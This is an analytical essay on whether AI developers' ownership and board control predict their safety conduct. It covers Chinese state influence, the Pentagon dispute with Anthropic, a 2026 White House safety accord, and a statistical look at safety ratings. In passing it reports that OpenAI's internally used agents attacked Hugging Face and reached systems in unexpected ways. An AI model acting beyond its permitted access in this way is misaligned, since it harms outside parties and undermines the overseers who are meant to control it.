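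But the gradient is a proposal for describing and improving projects, not evidence that more public ones are safer. Nobody has yet tested whether a project's position on the gradient predicts how much harm it causes or how thoroughly it tests its models. The gradient's criteria might also conflict with one another. Publishing a model's weights would make a project more accessible and open, and so more public, but it would also let anyone remove the model's safeguards.

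This conflict would become more serious if the campaigners achieved their main goal, a fully open model that matches the best commercial systems. Apertus's developers can publish nearly everything about it partly because it is not very dangerous. A model as capable as the best commercial systems would share their abilities in hacking and biology, and its public owners would have to decide whether to keep their promise of openness. That decision would be much better evidence of how carefully public developers handle risk than anything they have done so far.

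### How does the Chinese state influence private developers?

China's leading models come mostly from private companies, but the state can influence these companies without buying them, partly through guidance. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversaw the release of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a "toolbox" rather than a new law. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the regulator also guided the next version, released through two organisations under its control, with help from many of the country's leading technical experts.

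Version 3.0 divides risks into those within the technology itself, those that arise from its use, and those that follow indirectly. It also has a dedicated framework for AI agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Guidance like this could lead developers to test more, particularly if they expect it to become law, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

China's binding rules show more about what its government is willing to enforce. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A regulator would therefore regard a company as careful if it worked hard to stop its chatbot from discussing forbidden political subjects, even if the company did little to test whether the model could help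 an attacker.

The state also holds small stakes in some private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of the models that the Shanghai laboratory tested. A study that used Hsu and colleagues' 25% threshold for state ownership would miss this kind of influence. It is unclear whether the appointed director has ever affected a decision about AI model safety.

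In 2025, investment funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. A city that invests to build up a local industry may care more about growth than about slow, expensive tests. It might also protect the company from regulators, which could matter because Fisman and Wang found higher death rates at politically connected Chinese companies.

### The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

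The US government has pressured a developer as a customer. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The department later insisted on being able to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

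In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain, which also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged this in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

The contract itself gave the government little leverage, since $200 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The threat to Anthropic's other customers was much more serious. Ownership and funding would not have predicted this, because the government owned no part of Anthropic and provided very little of its money.

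Each side could claim to be acting responsibly. The department argued that elected governments and the law, not a private supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Hart and colleagues' example of a private company in charge of nuclear weapons supports that view. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

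Whoever was right, the government was using its power to remove a precaution. If Anthropic had been a state laboratory, the government could have ordered its managers to lift the restrictions and replaced them if they refused. The managers could have resigned, but they could hardly have taken the government to court. Private ownership made it possible for Anthropic to refuse, though its managers could also have chosen to comply.

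The dispute is also evidence of only one kind of care. Anthropic accepted negative consequences to prevent certain uses of its models, but this does not show how well it tests them. METR later criticized Anthropic's risk report over a different problem.

### The White House accord

Seven months after that confrontation, the same administration asked Anthropic for more precautions. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

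The government did not want the companies to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is therefore compatible with the government's position in its dispute with Anthropic. In both cases the government wanted powerful AI it could use, and in September it also wanted companies to keep that AI under control.

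At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

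The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents had done that at Hugging Face in the summer, so the accord addresses a real failure. If companies concentrate on what the government has asked for, they may give less attention to tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

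The deadlines are also easier to meet than they sound. Stan notes that the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and show it very little. Government inspectors visit American coal mines without an invitation from the owners, but AI developers will choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client. An auditor would be a stronger check if it had to publish its findings or report them directly to the government.

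The accord sets the same requirements for companies with very different owners, so its effects should vary. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's Foundation has one that can halt a release, so those companies may need to change little. At SpaceX, Musk can elect the whole board and therefore decide who sits on any committee that reviews his management. SpaceX could meet the deadline with a committee that isn't very independent of him.

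Neither Ai2 nor any state-owned developer signed the accord, which makes sense while their models are relatively weak. If governments build public models as powerful as commercial ones, they will have to decide whether to accept the same audits, and American regulators have found it harder to fine public power plants than private ones.

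## Do safety ratings of AI developers follow ownership?

Safety ratings follow ownership to some extent, but they follow several other things just as closely, including which companies answered the raters' questionnaire. In the latest edition of the AI Safety Index, which compares nine developers, the two mission-controlled ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, came first and second. They also had the two highest-scoring safety frameworks in a separate comparison, but they did less well in a transparency ranking.

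### How do the ratings work?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* uses 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a company survey. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. No company got more than a C+.

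In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks using only the published documents. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

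*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100 for what it disclosed about its main model, such as where the training data came from and how people use the product. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7, though the indicators also changed.

| Developer | Owner | Main funding | Who controls the board | Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Transparency, December 2025 |
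|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, staff and investors | Investors and sales | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats) | 2.66 | 34% | 4th |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | Investors and sales | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | 33% | 7th |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Advertising | Alphabet's two founders | 2.01 | 20% | 5th |
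| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Advertising | Zuckerberg | 1.32 | 21% | 9th |
| Z.ai | Investors, some linked to Chinese cities* | Investors and sales* | — | 0.88 | — | — |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a listed company | Alibaba's sales | — | 0.87 | — | 10th |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's sales and investors | Elon Musk | 0.65 | 16% | Joint last |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng* | High-Flyer, a hedge fund* | Liang* | 0.47 | — | 8th |
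| Mistral (France) | Private investors* | Investors and sales* | — | 0.33 | — | 11th |

*Ownership is as of July 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, or as of 2025 where marked with an asterisk. A dash marks a company that the raters left out or a point not established. Transparency places are out of 13.*

### Could the order be due to chance?

Suppose ownership had no effect and the nine companies finished in a random order. Anthropic and OpenAI could then take any of 36 pairs of places (9 × 8 ÷ 2), and only one of those pairs is first and second. The chance of that result is

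1 ÷ 36 = 2.8%

OpenAI led Google by only 0.27 points. If Google had overtaken it, pushing OpenAI to third, the chance of a result at least that good would have been 2 in 36, or 5.6%, which is above the 5% limit researchers often use for calling a result unlikely to be luck. The largest gap in the upper half of the ranking was 0.69 points, between Google and Meta, which are both listed companies.

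The 2.8% also assumes that someone chose to test mission control before seeing the ranking. Companies differ in so many ways that a few of those differences will match any ranking by luck. If someone tried ten unrelated features, each shared by two of the nine companies, the chance that at least one would pick out the top two is

1 − (35/36)¹⁰ = 25%

In fact, at least three other features divide this ranking just as neatly.

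| Feature | Companies that have it | Places | Chance of this in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-controlled | Anthropic, OpenAI | 1–2 | 1 in 36 |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2025 | The same two, Google, Meta | 1–4 | 1 in 126 |
| Answered the institute's survey | The same four, Z.ai | 1–5 | 1 in 126 |
| Founded before 2023 | The same five, Alibaba Cloud | 1–6 | 1 in 84 |

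By this arithmetic, all three have a stronger link with the scores than mission control does. Each link has a plausible explanation. Older companies have had longer to build safety teams, and companies that join an industry group may learn what good documents look like. Companies that answer the survey give the raters more to praise, and the index counts participation as one of its indicators. But a company that cares about safety may be more likely to do all of these things, and nine companies are too few to separate the explanations. A small change in scores could also reverse some of the matches. For example, Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

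Both mission-controlled developers are American, so country may also help explain their ratings. Among the five American companies alone, those two would come first and second by chance 1 time in 10. Chinese developers answer to binding rules, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the previous edition, found that these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law but admits that a fair comparison is difficult.

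Anthropic and OpenAI also led the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which rated seven companies. The companies, reviewers and indicators are mostly the same in each edition, so a bias in one would probably recur in the next. The editions are therefore not independent, and multiplying their odds together would be a mistake.

### Is ownership built into the scores?

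Part of the link between ownership and the Safety Index is circular, because one indicator, "Company Structure & Mandate", gives companies credit for legal arrangements that put safety ahead of profit. The indicator is part of the Governance and Accountability domain, where Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google a C−. A company can therefore gain points for having a trust or foundation even if that body has never changed a decision.

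A simple check is to remove the whole domain. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so

score without governance = (6 × overall score − governance score) ÷ 5

The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, and each grade covers a range of scores (a C runs from 2.0 up to 2.3), so a company's score without governance can only be calculated as a range. OpenAI's is between 2.28 and 2.34, and Google's is between 2.01 and 2.07. Removing governance leaves all nine companies in their original order, so the structure indicator doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second.

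Governance also makes up a quarter of Stelling and colleagues' scores, though they assess matters such as audits and board oversight, not who owns the company. Without that quarter, OpenAI scores 33%, Anthropic 29%, and Google and Meta 23% each.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Companies | Chance of two random companies doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | 1st | 2nd | 9 | 2.8% |
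| Safety Index without governance | 1st | 2nd | 9 | 2.8% |
| Safety frameworks | 1st | 2nd | 12 | 1.5% |
| Safety frameworks without governance | 2nd | 1st | 12 | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 4th | 7th | 13 | 32% |

*"At least as well" means that the two companies' places add up to the same number or less.*

The first four rows are not independent evidence, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI had collected for its own Safety Frameworks domain. If SaferAI's idea of a good framework happens to suit Anthropic and OpenAI, both ratings will favour them.

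Raters and companies also influence each other directly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi developer, which then came third in SaferAI's own ratings with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help, which may simply have made the framework better. But a high score can reflect familiarity with the raters' ideas as well as concern about risk.

Removing a domain also doesn't remove what the reviewers know, because the institute gave every reviewer the evidence on company structure along with everything else. The previous edition's evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), described Anthropic's structure as "Finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind" and Meta's as "For-profit company". Reading those descriptions might have made a reviewer a little more generous to Anthropic in other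 domains.

Of the ratings that don't score company structure, the transparency ranking is the best test because it covers how companies build, release and monitor their models. Mission-based control made much less difference in this ranking. OpenAI ranked below Google and Amazon. IBM, an ordinary listed company, came first with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs.

Those three companies, like Amazon, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Business customers may demand detailed information before they buy. If so, a developer's customer base affects its openness more than who appoints its board, although four companies are not much evidence for that either.

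The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all finished near the middle, whether or not they were mission-controlled. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. Among the six companies that the raters have assessed every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and its score roughly halved in one year. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout.

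### Did scores change when control changed?

Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems, because its country and age group stay the same. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, between the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Safety Index. Its score rose from 2.10 to 2.28. Google and Meta, two large American developers whose control did not change, rose from an average of 1.41 to 1.67. A difference-in-differences calculation gives

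(2.28 − 2.10) − (1.67 − 1.41) = −0.08

This difference is far too small to mean anything, especially in a comparison of one company with two others. The restructuring also left the nonprofit in charge, so even a perfectly accurate rating might not have changed much.

xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same period, during which it became part of SpaceX. The new owner is an unlikely cause, since Musk controlled xAI before and after. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

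Anthropic's scores are the most informative about mission control. Anthropic already led the index in July 2025, with a score of 2.64, and its score was almost the same a year later. Directors chosen by its trust first became a majority of the board nine months after the July 2025 rating. The trust existed throughout and may have had some influence, but Anthropic evidently did not need that majority to come first. The founders, who chose the structure, are again a simpler explanation.

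### Do high scores mean careful conduct?

All three ratings rely mainly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with strong safety practices and a vague framework could score lower than one with weak practices and a detailed framework. Meta slightly outscored Google in their ratings because it described its threat scenarios and its monitoring of released models more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

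The Safety Index's Current Harms domain, which covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and reported incidents, comes closest to measuring harm. Anthropic came first with a B−, but OpenAI and Google both got a C. Meta got a D−, below Z.ai and Alibaba, which each got a C−. xAI failed, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including children.

On the measure nearest to actual harm, mission control did not clearly separate OpenAI from Google. This measure is also flawed, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has more opportunities to hurt someone than one with few users, and it gets more attention from journalists and lawyers. The institute also thinks that benchmarks and known incidents understate the real harm.

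The reviewers placed OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. A few weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove the grade wrong, since developers with weaker tests might have fared worse. But readers could not have seen the danger from OpenAI's rank, and the reviewers' comments were more useful. They noted that outside experts had finished testing an OpenAI model only after "some period of broad internal use", and the index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. The attack came from models that OpenAI was using internally.

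### Which developers kept their promises?

Whether companies keep their promises is a stricter test of conduct. One such promise was the pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list 12 developers that had kept it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute.

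Both mission-controlled developers kept this promise, but so did ten of the other 16 on the list. If someone picked two of these 18 developers at random, the chance that both had published a framework would be

(12 × 11) ÷ (18 × 17) = 43%

so their success says little about mission control. Nor does the state laboratory's failure say much about public ownership, because it is a single case.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise. xAI counts as having kept its promise to publish, although the final version of its framework, published in August 2025, left out the draft's specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Those limits would have been the hardest part to obey. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous month, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack capabilities.

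Promises to pause development have not lasted well under any form of ownership. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some new commitments depend on what competitors do. One reviewer especially criticized Anthropic, saying its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

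Here the two mission-controlled developers behaved much like two of their listed competitors. This is stronger evidence than a difference of a few tenths of a point between their average grades, because a promise to pause is one of the most commercially demanding a developer can make. If a foundation or trust protected a company's mission from competitive pressure, one would expect the effect to show in such promises.

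Despite their weaker promises, OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Someone who judged them only by their frameworks would have underestimated how willing they were to stop temporarily.

### Do Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put money first?

Lévesque compared companies' structures with their conduct instead of scoring them. She chose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because they have different structures but similar stated missions. OpenAI has also changed its structure over time, which lets her compare one company under different structures. She concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests.

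As evidence of financial pressure on developers, she cites Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and its operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These figures show that Anthropic has relied on outside money, but not what it did when safety and profit conflicted. The loss was less than 4% of revenue, so Anthropic needed investors more to pay for its expansion than to cover its losses.

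AI developers do not always put financial gain ahead of caution. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Lévesque could not have considered Anthropic's delay to its next model, which came 11 days after her study appeared.

She could reply that these decisions were good business, since a reputation for safety attracts customers and a disaster would be ruinous. That may be partly true, but if every expensive precaution counts as a clever investment, no decision could be evidence against her conclusion. A fair test would require deciding in advance what counts as a real sacrifice, such as a long delay that loses customers to a competitor.

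The Pentagon dispute is also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that Anthropic's structure made it harder for the company to present commercial growth as part of its mission, whereas OpenAI had built commerce into its governance. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon even though a charity controls it, so control by a mission-focused body cannot alone explain why the two companies acted differently.

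Anthropic's refusal does not show how it treats military work in general, either. The Safety Index's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's model, but that the use had stayed within its limits because a human made the final decision.

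In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the full study, Lévesque (2026) makes the narrower claim that structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. This fits the evidence better, since all three companies weakened their promises to pause despite having different structures.

The differences in their ratings hardly count against this narrower claim, because Lévesque is writing about decisions in which benefiting the public is expensive, and much of what the ratings reward is cheap. For example, Anthropic gets credit for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models), but publishing them costs it very little. A company could rank first on dozens of cheap precautions and still reject any precaution that would cost it a billion dollars.

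If anything, the ratings are evidence against a different claim, that structure and safety are unrelated. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in two comparisons, even without the governance scores. But that could be because founders who worry about AI both set up unusual structures and write better safety documents, which would be consistent with Lévesque's conclusion.

A better test would compare what each company chose when safety required a known sacrifice, such as a delay. The public knows about only a few of these decisions, mostly ones in which the company chose caution, because companies have little reason to announce that they considered a delay and rejected it.

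Lévesque also predicts that companies will have less incentive to put their missions first once they list their shares, although listing gives activist shareholders and securities regulators new ways to hold them to their promises. The next editions of the Safety Index could partly test this. If Anthropic's grades fall after it lists while those of Google, whose parent company is already listed, stay the same, that would support her prediction, provided the raters have not changed their methods.
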